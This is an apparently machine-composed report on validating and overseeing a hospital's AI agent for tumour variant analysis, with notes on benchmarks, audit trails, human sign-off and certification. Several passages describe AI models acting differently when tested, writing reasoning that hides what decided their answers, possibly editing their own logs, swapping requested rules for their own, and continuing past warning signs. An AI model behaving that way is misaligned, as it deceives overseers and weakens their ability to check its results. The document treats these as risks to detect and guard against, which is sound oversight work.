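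Controlled experiments are easier to run on an agent than on staff, because the hospital can give the agent the same sample twice and it will have no memory of the first attempt. Suppose staff submit 200 solved variants once as "validation samples" and once as ordinary patients, with everything else unchanged. Suppose also that the agent gets 14 variants wrong only when they carry a patient label, and four wrong only when they carry a test label. If the label made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. That would justify a larger experiment. This method measures whether the label changes the verdict, which matters more than whether the agent remarks on being tested.

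### How well analysis agents perform

Published tests give very different impressions of how good these agents are. Fa and colleagues tested agents on ten standard pipelines, including ones for measuring gene activity and finding the variant behind a family's cystic fibrosis. They ran each model in a harness, the software that lets it use tools and files, and used another language model, GPT-5.1, to judge what share of the required steps each agent completed. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100%, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The best model with public weights, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%.

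The same agents were much less reliable when the researchers interfered with the task. With GPT-5.2, they tried three kinds of interference, once per task:

- **Corrupted files:** The agent identified the problem in seven of ten tasks, but in several of those it carried on anyway. In the cystic fibrosis task it missed scrambled family information and produced a wrong result.
- **Decoy files:** It wrongly used them in two tasks. In one, it selected every file with a certain ending and so included the wrong organism.
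- **Padded instructions:** Extra text on a related subject reduced completion by an average of 28 percentage points. In three tasks the agent kept restating the request and then stopped without doing the work.

In *VariantBench*, Bhowmick, Rahmatpour and colleagues tested something closer to the hospital's task. Their 118 problems use public data from published studies and cover finding variants, checking data quality and interpreting results. They ran 26 combinations of model and harness three times on each problem, for a total of 9,204 runs. A fixed program marked each final answer, which passed only if every part was right. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 shared the highest pass rate, 42.1% (95% confidence interval 33.8–50.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol passed all three attempts on 38 problems and none on 59.

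Scoring explains much of the difference. Fa and colleagues told their grader to put evidence of completion ahead of numerical accuracy. An agent that aligns the reads, finds variants, applies an unsuitable filter and writes a tidy report has completed every step, but its list of variants is wrong. Fa and colleagues' tasks are also routine pipelines, whereas many VariantBench problems depend on noticing something unusual in the data. Bhowmick and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.5 while building VariantBench, and acknowledge that they may have inadvertently selected problems that are hard for that model. The difference can't be due to Fa and colleagues using newer models, because VariantBench's were newer.

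The most relevant example for the hospital is a patient with bone cancer whose doctors had designed a personal vaccine from the tumour's mutations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried three times to pick the target genes, and both missed several that the doctors had used. Both had set strict cutoffs for variant allele frequency (VAF), and they also discarded one mutation because an earlier program had flagged it.

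Scores are also moderate on later, more specialised tests. *EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) contains short problems about chemical marks on DNA and other features that affect gene activity. LatchBio's *Quantifying frontier model performance* covers antibody drug discovery, and Shaked and Nagisetty used long analyses with about seven linked questions each. The scores in the table aren't directly comparable because each test counts success differently.

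| Source | Test | What the score measures | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fa and colleagues | 10 standard pipelines | Share of steps completed | 100% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Bhowmick and colleagues | 118 problems about genetic variants | Attempts with a fully correct answer | 42.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 106 problems about gene regulation | Attempts with a correct answer | 45.0% (GPT-5.5) |
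| *GeneBench-Pro* | 129 simulated problems, mostly in genetics | Pass rate | 31.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) |
| LatchBio | 100 problems in antibody discovery | Pass rate | 53% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Shaked and Nagisetty | 97 long analyses | Average mark, with partial credit | 0.57 out of 1 (Claude Opus 5) |

Performance is improving quickly. On *GeneBench-Pro*, the pass rate of OpenAI's standard models rose from 4.9% with GPT-5.2 to 28.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a hospital should test current models itself instead of relying on this table. A low score also doesn't mean that people would do better. In an older study described in *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software*, 23 expert groups analysed data from patients with known genetic disorders, and only a third reported any of the known variants.

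The hospital may learn more from how the agents fail than from their scores. *GeneBench-Pro* found that models often notice a warning sign in the data but don't change the analysis in response, much as GPT-5.2 noticed corrupted files and continued. Shaked and Nagisetty found that agents often replaced the selection rule in the request with their own. The hospital could therefore use ordinary software to stop a run when a file fails a check, and to compare the cutoff the agent used with the one it was given.

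### Better ways to test an agent

The simplest improvement is to use unpublished samples. The hospital has an archive of tumours that specialists have already judged, and it can confirm the answers by digital PCR. If these answers have never left the hospital, nobody could have trained a model on them. If the hospital rents its model, each test sends the case to the supplier's computers, so the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping it or using it for training. *GeneBench-Pro* shows how a developer can share tests without publishing them. OpenAI released ten problems, gave 50 others to an independent tester and kept the rest. This arrangement is especially useful when the test's developer also sells some of the models, as OpenAI does.

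Fresh samples in every round prevent answers from leaking between rounds. Proficiency programmes already work this way, but they have to keep finding or making new samples. The samples also need to look ordinary, because an agent might recognise a test from a file named "HG002", a missing clinical history or unusually even sequencing depth.

The hospital can make recognition harder by mixing solved cases into routine work under invented patient names. If it inserted two a week, it would have 104 results a year, about seven times as many as a proficiency programme with 15 samples provides. Staff who didn't know about the cases would also handle them normally, so this would test the whole process. The hospital would need software that reliably stops the invented patients' reports from entering a real medical record or reaching a doctor.

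Checking real cases afterwards is better still. The hospital lets the agent finish a week's work, then picks some of its verdicts at random and has specialists or digital PCR check them. Specialists should judge each variant without seeing the agent's verdict, or they may simply agree with it. The agent can't recognise these cases as tests or know the answers in advance, because the cases are chosen and checked only after it has finished. But this works only once the agent is in use or running alongside the specialists, so the hospital still needs other samples for the first validation.

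Finally, the hospital can split a tumour sample and send half to a second laboratory, which also produces an answer that no model has seen. The two laboratories may disagree even when neither is wrong, because different parts of a tumour can carry different mutations. Extracting the DNA before dividing it helps avoid this. Agreement may also be misleading if both laboratories use the same model, so the second laboratory should use a different method. The hospital can't do this with proficiency testing samples, because CLIA bans sending them to another laboratory for analysis. Congress later passed a further law on the practice, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022).

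### Questions without an agreed answer

All of these methods need a correct answer to compare with. If a proficiency programme can't reach 80% agreement among either its referees or its participants, it may leave the sample ungraded. Suppose only seven of ten referee laboratories call a doubtful variant real. The variant may then go ungraded if the participants are just as divided. A programme that relies on consensus would therefore tend to exclude the cases for which the hospital wants an agent. Digital PCR can settle many of them because whether the DNA carries the mutation doesn't depend on what specialists think.

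Exploratory analysis often has no such fact to measure. Fa and colleagues consider only four of their ten tasks suitable for a simple pass or fail, because reasonable scientists could use different methods and reach different conclusions. They ran one of the other tasks, a comparison of genes across organisms, four times, and the results had almost nothing in common. Bhowmick and colleagues revised or removed problems if reasonable methods gave incompatible answers. This makes their scores more trustworthy, but of little use for judging open-ended work.

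If a doctor asks the agent to "find anything in this tumour that might affect treatment", the hospital can plant a few known findings and count how many the agent reports. That count doesn't cover findings that nobody planted, so the hospital should have a specialist or a validated test confirm any finding the agent reports before a doctor acts on it.

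## Records, reconstruction and human sign-off

When no test can show whether an agent's answer is right, a laboratory depends on a record of how the agent reached it and on a person who takes responsibility for it. The central requirement of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is that an outsider must be able to work out from the records what happened in a study. That requirement suits an agent unusually well, although GLP doesn't cover hospitals' tests on patients.

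### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of all those done in private US laboratories. In some of its rat studies, staff left dead animals until their tissue had decomposed, and replaced them with live ones without recording the change. A laboratory assistant later testified to watching a supervisor make up body weights for periods when none had been measured. Prosecutors charged that one "two-year" study included many animals that had been in it for much less time, and that its mortality tables left out deaths.

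FDA found inconsistent data in an IBT study in 1976. A wider FDA survey then found similar problems at other laboratories, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a history from RQA, an association of research quality professionals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1983) reported that a court had found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and false statements. EPA had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting.

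IBT's reports looked rigorous, so reading them more carefully would not have exposed the fraud. Regulators needed a way to check a report against what the staff had done. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) provides one through four safeguards.

| Safeguard | What FDA requires | What it could have exposed at IBT |
|---|---|---|
| Study plan, or protocol | The study director signs it at the start, and every later change needs approval | Animals that spent too little time in a "two-year" study |
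| Single study director | One scientist answers for the study's conduct, interpretation and reporting | Who accepted a report with missing measurements |
| Raw data | The laboratory keeps the original records needed to reconstruct the report | Body weights with no measurement behind them |
| Independent quality assurance unit | People outside the study inspect it as it proceeds and compare the report with the raw data | Replaced animals and missing deaths |

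The FDA rule became the basis for the OECD's principles, according to RQA's *Global Acceptance of Good Laboratory Practice in the 1980s*. Under the OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981), a regulator may rely on a two-year study from a foreign laboratory it has never visited. Repeating the study would take another two years, so the regulator must be able to check it from the records.

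### Electronic records and signatures

The OECD's *Application of GLP Principles to Computerised Systems* (2016) applies this demand to software. It requires an audit trail, a record of every action that affected the data's content or meaning. A change must not hide the original entry, and the trail must show who made the change and when. For example, if an analyst reprocesses an instrument's output, the system keeps both versions and permanently marks the new one. Every result must also be traceable to the exact configuration of the system that produced it.

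FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called Part 11, sets similar rules for electronic records that FDA's regulations require. The computer system must generate the audit trail, timestamp each entry and, where appropriate, enforce the permitted order of steps.

If the hospital's agent worked under a specialist's login, the audit trail would attribute the agent's actions to the specialist, so the agent needs its own account. The OECD forbids study staff from changing the audit trail's settings, because they have an interest in the data. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to edit or delete files there, including its own log, so the logging software should run somewhere the agent can't reach.

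An agent cannot sign anything under Part 11, which defines an electronic signature as the legal equivalent of an individual's handwritten one. Each signature belongs to one person and must state that person's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. A specialist who gave the agent a password to approve its own reports would violate Part 11. The OECD adds that pressing a key while logged in doesn't count as signing, and that the signer must at least enter the password again.

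GLP guidance contains little about AI specifically. The OECD's list of frequently asked questions has no entry on AI, even after an update in August 2026. However, that update added, in an answer about databases, that a laboratory must be able to show that all data processing "can be fully reconstructed". More general advice comes from FDA (2026) and EMA, which in January released ten principles for using AI to generate evidence throughout a drug's life cycle. ISPE has also extended GAMP, its guidance on computer systems in regulated industries, to AI.

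### Reconstructing a run and repeating it

The hospital repeats a run by giving the agent the same tumour again and comparing the two reports. An outsider reconstructs a run by following the records from the original reads to the original report and checking that each step happened and led to the next.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) requires records complete enough to reconstruct a study. Toxicologists don't expect a second group of rats to die on the same days as the first, but the records must show when each rat in the first group died. Software validation relies much more on repeated tests giving the same result. An agent whose answers vary between runs can't meet that requirement, but it can still leave a complete record of each run.

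AVA rescued the variant on chromosome 2 by writing a script to look for misplaced reads, and this case shows how reconstruction could work. If the record holds the reads, the script, the computing environment and every output, an outsider can rerun the script on the same reads and check that it again finds no misplaced ones. The model's outputs in effect become raw data, like the readings of an instrument. The model itself doesn't have to be rerun, because the record already contains its choices, so the method works even after the supplier has retired the model.

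If the outsider repeated the whole run instead, the sub-agent might not write the script and might reject the mutation. That would be useful evidence about repeatability, but it wouldn't show whether the original report described the original analysis honestly.

The hospital's record of a run would need at least the following:

| What the record holds | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
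| Request and input files | The doctor's wording, and a digital fingerprint of the read files | Whether the agent analysed the right patient's sample |
| Versions of all five parts | Model, instructions, tools, memory and computing environment | Whether this was the validated agent |
| Everything the model received and produced | Prompts, retrieved notes and the model's replies | What information was available at each decision |
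| Every tool call, with settings and outputs | A VAF cutoff of 8%, and the list of variants it removed | Whether the same call gives the same output |
| Scripts written during the run | The search for misplaced reads | Whether the code does what the agent's report claims |
| Failed and abandoned attempts | Two other filters that the agent tried first | Whether the agent chose among several results |
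| Human decisions | Who approved a cutoff, when, and what that person had seen | Who was responsible |

Abandoned attempts are easy to overlook. Suppose an artefact has a 5% chance of getting past each of three independent filters. If the agent tries all three and keeps the list with the most mutations, the chance that the artefact passes at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A record of only the final filter would look the same as the record of an agent that had tried no others.

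A hospital that rents its model can't complete this record, because the supplier may add hidden instructions or change its servers. The hospital can still save everything it sent and received, which is enough to replay the tools. To investigate why the model made a strange choice, staff would also need to run the same model again, preferably many times, and only a hospital with its own copy can count on being able to do that.

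Reconstruction also has a more basic limit, since even a complete record doesn't ensure that the analysis was sound. If the agent uses an unsuitable filter, an outsider can replay it and get the same wrong list, so the hospital also needs performance figures. But when a mistake comes to light, the record lets staff find the step that caused it and search for other patients whose runs included that step. Baggerly and Coombes had to infer the Duke team's methods from its published results because they had no such record.

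GLP's rules on software are harder for an agent to meet than its rules on records. According to the OECD document, systems coded for a particular study carry the highest inherent risk, because nobody has experience of using them, and should be validated before use. A script that an agent writes for one patient fits that description. The OECD is more flexible about laboratory methods, and allows a study to start before they are fully validated, as long as the validation is finished before anyone treats the results as valid. The hospital could follow the same principle by withholding any verdict that depends on a new script until staff have tested the script. This would delay that verdict but not the rest of the patient's report.

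### Written reasons and actual causes

Replay can confirm that the sub-agent's script found no misplaced reads, but not that the model accepted the mutation because of this finding. The model may have accepted it because it recognised a well-known cancer gene, then written a justification about the reads. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to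 current ones.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, reached a more encouraging result in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, the model has difficulty keeping the important ones out of its text. Using a hint to answer a multiple-choice question requires no such steps. Judging a doubtful variant is probably in between, because a model can recognise a gene at once but has to run a program to count the reads.

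Kang and Hsu's compliance tests and the UK AI Security Institute's replays, both from 2026, also give reason to doubt what models say about their own behaviour. These results concern such statements rather than the reasoning models write during a task, but a hospital might be tempted to rely on either.

The hospital can test whether a stated reason affected the verdict by changing the evidence behind it. Staff could restart the chromosome 2 case just after the script runs, replace its output with a false report of many misplaced reads, and let the sub-agent continue. Because the verdict varies between runs, they would repeat this perhaps 20 times and compare the results with 20 runs that received the true output. If the sub-agent accepts the mutation equally often in both sets, the script's finding had little influence, even if the sub-agent cited it in its justification.

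Specialists may also write down reasons that weren't what persuaded them. Under GLP, the quality assurance unit checks whether the report matches the raw data, not what anyone was thinking, and the hospital can do the same with an agent. A written justification then helps a reviewer choose which data to look at, and the reviewer uses those data to decide whether the verdict stands.

### A plan that the agent revises

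Under GLP, the study director approves the plan before the work starts. Any later change also needs approval, and the quality assurance unit checks that nobody departed from the plan without authorisation. In a multi-site study, the director can delegate parts of the work to other investigators, but the OECD's principles don't let the director delegate approval of the plan or its amendments. Since even a senior scientist at another site can't approve changes, it would be odd to let an agent do so.

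An agent that revises its plan for every tumour would therefore need one or more signatures for each tumour. The hospital could reduce the number of signatures by approving a range of choices instead of a fixed sequence. The plan might permit two aligners, three detection programs and a VAF cutoff between 5% and 8%, and require the comparison with healthy tissue in every case. Any choice outside these limits is an amendment, and software stops the run until the responsible professional has approved it.

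This arrangement binds the agent only if the limits rule something out. Approving a plan in advance doesn't restrict the agent if the plan permits "any suitable filter". Staff can detect a poorly written plan by counting how often the agent asks to go beyond it. If it asks in half of all cases, the plan doesn't fit the work, and if it never asks, staff should check whether the limits exclude anything the agent might do.

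### The Purolea letter

A case from April 2026 shows how a regulator treats a company that leaves such judgements to an agent. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected it in October 2025 and reported its findings in *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026). The inspector saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes.

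The company told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. The inspectors pointed out that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product of the required quality. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because the agent "never told" it.

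FDA applied an existing rule, 21 CFR 211.22(c), rather than a new one on AI. The rule makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The company could draft documents with AI but had to check that they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. If it resumes production, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent that it uses for this work. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), also thought that FDA objected to the lack of review, not to drafting with AI.

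The letter supports the view that existing rules assign responsibility when an agent makes a mistake. FDA did not accept as an excuse that the agent had not mentioned process validation. It takes the same approach to contractors, which it regards as extensions of the manufacturer. The OECD similarly holds a laboratory's management responsible for evaluating software that another company hosts. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not easily blame its agent's supplier for a wrong report.

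But Purolea is an extreme case. The company would have broken several rules without any AI, and apparently nobody there knew enough to recognise bad advice. The letter doesn't show how FDA would treat a competent laboratory whose reviewer read everything and still missed an error. It also concerns documents, which staff can study for as long as they like, whereas a hospital's agent may judge dozens of variants in a day.

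Omissions, such as the missing process validation, are particularly hard for a reviewer to find. Someone who checked every document the agent wrote might approve them all without noticing that one was missing. The reviewer needs a list of what should be there, compiled independently of the agent. For the hospital, this is a list of required steps, and the reviewer also needs access to the variants the agent rejected as well as those it accepted.

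### Human review in place of testing

Draft Annex 22, the European proposal that would keep language models out of critical drug manufacturing, allows a company to test a model less if a person makes the decision with the model's help. PIC/S would then require the company to write the operator's responsibility into the description of intended use, train the operator, monitor how consistently the operator performs and keep records. Someone may have to review or test every output, depending on the risk and how much the model has been tested. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, considers these requirements harder to meet than the testing, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

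Whether the exchange makes patients safer depends on the reviewer. Let e be the agent's error rate, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. The table applies this to 2,000 doubtful variants a year, with a reviewer who wrongly overturns 1% of correct verdicts.

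| Agent's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors a year without review | Errors a year with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 100 | 59 |
| 5% | 20% | 100 | 99 |
| 1% | 60% | 20 | 28 |

A reviewer who catches one error in five adds almost nothing here. When the agent is more accurate, even a reviewer who catches most errors makes the results worse, because they will overturn some of the many correct verdicts by mistake.

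Reviewers can miss a large share of errors when they see the computer's answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly. Judging tumour variants is a different task, but it also requires an expert to decide whether an unclear pattern is real.

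The hospital can test its reviewers by planting wrong verdicts among the agent's real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. As with the agent, showing with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 95% of errors takes 59 planted errors with no misses. The hospital also has to plant correct verdicts to measure w. A laboratory that chooses human review to avoid testing the agent has to test its reviewers instead.

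Specialists are less likely to over-rely on the agent if they judge the reads before they see its verdict, but this takes as long as working without the agent. The hospital could reserve this order of review for variants that would change a patient's treatment, and for a random sample of the others.

### Reviewing a run before it ends

A specialist who sees only the final list of mutations cannot question the ones an earlier filter removed. The list may look normal even if the agent set the filter's cutoff too high, so a reviewer has to see the cutoff before the agent relies on it.

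Under GLP, FDA already requires the quality assurance unit to inspect each study at suitable intervals and to report serious problems immediately, while staff can still correct them. Inspectors have time to visit an animal study because it lasts months, but an agent may finish analysing a tumour in minutes, so software has to pause the run for inspection. The hospital could pause each run after the agent has chosen its tools, reference genome and cutoffs, again when a verdict depends on a new script, and before the report goes to a doctor.

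These pauses take time. If a specialist spent ten minutes reviewing the intermediate steps for each of 2,000 variants a year, the reviews would take about 333 hours. If the software paused only the 10% of cases that involved a new script or a choice outside the plan, they would take about 33 hours. The software must use fixed rules to decide which cases to pause, because an agent left to decide might fail to report the choices that most needed attention.

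The record should include what was on the reviewer's screen and how long it was open. Part 11 already requires the time of each signature. If a specialist approved 40 variants in two minutes, the timestamps are good evidence that nobody reviewed the variants, even though all 40 signatures are valid.

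## What a certificate for an agent could cover

By this point the hospital may have test results for a locked version of its agent, complete run records and reviewers who have shown they catch wrong verdicts. A patient, or another hospital that wants to use the agent, can't easily examine all of this and may want an outside body to vouch for it. None of the five sets of rules provides a certificate designed for an agent. Whoever issued one would first have to decide whether to certify the agent as a product, a method, part of a laboratory or something like a member of staff.

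### The agent as a product

A company that sells an agent to hospitals could ask FDA to clear it as a device, like the cholesterol instrument. A central evaluation can be much larger than a hospital's own. For example, 30 hospitals could together supply the 2,995 doubtful variants needed to show 99.9% reliability. FDA could also authorise planned changes in advance, and a company can recall a faulty device everywhere at once.

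The main objection is that each hospital adds its own instructions, tools and databases to the company's agent, so FDA might clear a configuration that no hospital uses.

FDA may have no authority over an agent that a hospital builds for itself. In May 2024, FDA issued a rule that would have treated tests developed by laboratories as devices. It expected the rule to affect about 79,000 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories and to cost between $12.6 billion and $79 billion over 20 years. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology both sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025.

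The court's reasoning, as Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, sets it out, had three main steps:

- The law defines a device with words such as "instrument", "machine" and "implant", all of which refer to physical objects.
- A laboratory test is a professional service that uses such objects. A radiologist who reads an X-ray relies on a device, but the reading is not itself a device.
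- Congress passed CLIA in 1988 to regulate laboratories. That would have made little sense if FDA already had authority over their tests.

FDA had argued that CLIA covers how well laboratories perform tests, while device law covers how well the tests are designed. The government did not appeal, and FDA formally rescinded the rule in September 2025.

The hospital therefore probably doesn't need FDA clearance to use an agent it built for its own tumour test. This is less clear if a company and a hospital develop the agent together, because the court defined these tests as the work of a single laboratory and did not discuss shared development. An article in the National Law Review calls this distinction inconsistent and predicts lawsuits over it. According to the article, the opinion also implies that software can't be a device because it is intangible. FDA evidently disagrees, since it is working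 out how to evaluate devices that use generative AI.

The ruling also leaves most laboratory-developed tests without a federal rule on clinical validity, as Papagiannopoulos points out. Clinical validity is how accurately a test identifies or predicts a medical condition, and CLIA doesn't address it. Under CLIA, the hospital must show that its agent finds the mutations in a tumour's DNA, but not that those mutations predict how the patient will respond to a drug.

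### The agent as a method

If the agent counts as a method, each laboratory validates it for its own use, as it would a sequencing pipeline. The evidence then comes from the laboratory's own configuration, samples and staff. CAP favours this approach for AI generally. Albert (2025) reports in CAP's magazine that laboratories must fully validate an AI tool even if the FDA has cleared it.

The University of Texas Medical Branch did this before adopting a program that looks for prostate cancer on digital slides. A pathologist selected 318 slides from the archive, including rare forms of cancer and harmless tissue that resembles it, and rechecked every diagnosis. The program rated all 104 cancerous slides as having a high or medium probability of cancer, and gave a high rating to only two of the 214 benign ones. If the slides came from different patients, the formula behind the 59-case minimum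 gives 95% confidence that the program would flag at least 97% of similar cancers. The pathologists still read every slide. The program rates images but doesn't plan an analysis as an agent does, so the same study would test an agent less completely.

Federal advisers have also treated algorithms as part of a laboratory's method. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC) advises the US government on CLIA, and one of its workgroups discussed AI in 2022 and made nonbinding recommendations. According to CLIAC's *CLIA Regulations Assessment Workgroup Meeting Summary Report*, the workgroup wanted CLIA's definition of a test system to include any algorithm that helps generate the result. It recommended that laboratories use static algorithms for testing and revalidate them after each update. An algorithm that keeps retraining itself would fit the current rules only if the laboratory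 revalidated it continuously.

The main objection to local validation is that it duplicates work. If 50 hospitals each tested the same agent on 600 doubtful variants, their specialists would have to determine 30,000 correct answers in total. Each hospital would still have only 600 cases to rely on, and might not learn about failures that the others had found.

### The agent as part of an accredited laboratory

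A laboratory's scope is the list of work it is accredited to do. According to INAB's *Flexible scope for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2024), a policy from the Irish accreditation body, a scope lists the material tested, the property measured and the technique, but not always the equipment. The hospital's scope might therefore read "tumour tissue, single-letter variants, DNA sequencing", with no mention of an agent.

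Under a fixed scope, the laboratory must ask the accreditation body before it adopts a new method. Under a flexible scope, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), it may change a method, validate the change and start using it without a formal request each time. The accreditation body must first check that the laboratory can handle this freedom. According to ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation*, this check involves a risk analysis and a review of the laboratory's competence.

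Accreditation schemes differ in how much they let a laboratory change. *Flexible Scopes* (2025), from the American accreditation body PJLA, sets out six codes, F0 to F5. F0 permits no changes, while F1 lets the laboratory test a new material or adopt the latest revision of a standard method. Only qualified staff may authorise and validate changes, and they must record who changed what, when and how. The laboratory must include the changes in its internal audits and tell its clients and the accreditation body about them. In Germany, DAkkS has a category for medical laboratories in which only the version of a test method may change.

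An accreditation body can approve a laboratory's ability to judge changes for itself, which suits an agent whose model needs replacing every year or so. The hospital could validate the new version and put it into use without waiting for an assessor. A predetermined change control plan gives a device maker similar freedom, but only for the particular changes FDA has authorised.

However, only the laboratory can use this flexibility, and it must do so before it reports results. A flexible scope therefore covers new versions of the agent but not the scripts that the agent writes during a run.

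The strongest argument for accrediting the laboratory is that it covers everything around the agent, including sample handling, records and the people who review verdicts. The main objection is that accreditation may reveal almost nothing about the agent itself. A doctor reading the hospital's accreditation scope couldn't tell which model assessed a patient's variants. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, acknowledges that a scope describing only technical boundaries may not help users who need precise detail.

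This approach also relies on the laboratory's leaders to understand what they are controlling. According to the CLIAC workgroup's notes, the vast majority of CLIA laboratory directors lack the knowledge to review reports that interpret variants from sequencing. The workgroup wanted outside companies that analyse laboratory data to hold CLIA certificates too, because a company could filter out a real variant without the laboratory learning that it existed. A company that ran the hospital's agent on its own computers could do the same.

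### The agent as a member of staff

Laboratories already rely on human analysts whose answers vary, and they assess whether these people can do the work. CLIA requires this assessment for everyone who performs tests beyond the simplest category. According to CMS's *Assessing Personnel Competency*, a qualified assessor must carry out six procedures for each test a person performs. The laboratory does this twice in the person's first year of testing patients' samples and at least once a year afterwards.

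The six procedures transfer to an agent surprisingly well.

| What the assessor does with a person | Equivalent for the hospital's agent |
|---|---|
| Watches the person perform routine tests | Follows some routine runs step by step |
| Monitors how the person records and reports results | Compares the agent's reports with its tools' outputs |
| Reviews intermediate results and quality records | Inspects the filters, cutoffs and rejected variants |
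| Watches the person check and maintain instruments | Checks that the agent notices a failed or outdated tool |
| Gives the person samples with known answers, including blind ones | Submits solved variants under invented patient names |
| Assesses problem-solving | Gives the agent a corrupted file or makes a tool crash |

An agent is easier to assess than a person in some respects. It can judge 300 test variants overnight, and its run record lists every command it issued.

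The closest human counterpart to an analysis agent is the bioinformatician who runs a sequencing pipeline. CLIAC's *Next Generation Sequencing (NGS) Workgroup Meeting Summary Report* proposes a new way for them to qualify under CLIA. One route requires a degree in a field such as bioinformatics or computer science and at least a year of documented training in clinical analysis. The proposed duties include developing and modifying pipelines and resolving problems, which is much of what an analysis agent does.

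The comparison between an agent and a human analyst becomes less accurate when several hospitals use the same agent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any one analyst consistently misjudges a certain kind of variant. If 20 hospitals each employ a different analyst, on average one hospital will have this fault, and the chance that all 20 have it is practically zero. If the hospitals instead use copies of one agent with the same 5% chance of the fault, the average is still one hospital, but either all 20 have the fault or none do. If they all have it, a second opinion from another of these hospitals won't reveal it.

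A small yearly assessment is reassuring about a person partly because a degree and supervised experience suggest that the person also understands related cases. CMS says that training and competency assessment are separate and that neither replaces the other. An agent has no equivalent of supervised experience, and rewording a request may be enough to make it fail. The hospital would therefore need many more test cases for an agent than for a new employee.

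Responsibility for an agent's work stays with the laboratory, as it did with the company in the Purolea letter, because an agent can't lose a job or a licence over misconduct as an employee can. Laboratory staff must also correct or report any problem that could affect a result, whereas *GeneBench-Pro* found that models often detect a warning sign and continue anyway.

Yearly assessment doesn't suit an agent either, because an agent's abilities can change as soon as somebody replaces its model, while a person's rarely change overnight. CMS says staff should be trained and competent on a new method before they report patients' results, and the hospital could apply the same rule to each new version of the agent. The comparison with staff gives the hospital a good list of tests, but the agent still can't hold a qualification or take responsibility as a person can.

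### Guidance from professional bodies

CAP has published advice on AI but no formal guideline. A 2024 concept paper by Matthew Hanna and colleagues made 15 recommendations for evaluating machine learning models in pathology. They did not think there was enough published evidence for a guideline. By December 2025 Hanna, who chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert that the field was close to having enough evidence, and that the committee might soon start work on a guideline.

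The committee was also writing a practical guide that covers an AI tool from the original idea through validation to monitoring. It planned to submit the guide to CAP's journal, *Archives of Pathology & Laboratory Medicine*, in 2026. The guide would then have to pass review, so the hospital can't count on having it in time to validate its agent.

There is no settled rule for how often a laboratory should check an AI tool. Hanna, who works at the University of Pittsburgh, says that everyone agrees on the need for monitoring, but "we still haven't figured out all the details". The staff there wrote their own procedures. They run daily controls on a program that measures stained tissue, and check monthly whether that program and others have drifted from their original output. They aim to test some programs against known answers at least every six months.

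Outside the laboratory, RAPS's *AI in regulatory* reports that a conference panel in November 2026 gave similar advice, recommending a risk-based, life-cycle approach to the AI tools that regulatory staff use in their own work. None of this advice specifies what evidence a hospital needs for an agent that chooses its own steps.

### VITAL, a framework for validating agents

The drug industry has produced the most detailed attempt to specify that evidence. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for agents that help plan and run clinical trials. The researchers are from the drug company AstraZeneca, the chip maker NVIDIA, the clinical research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine.

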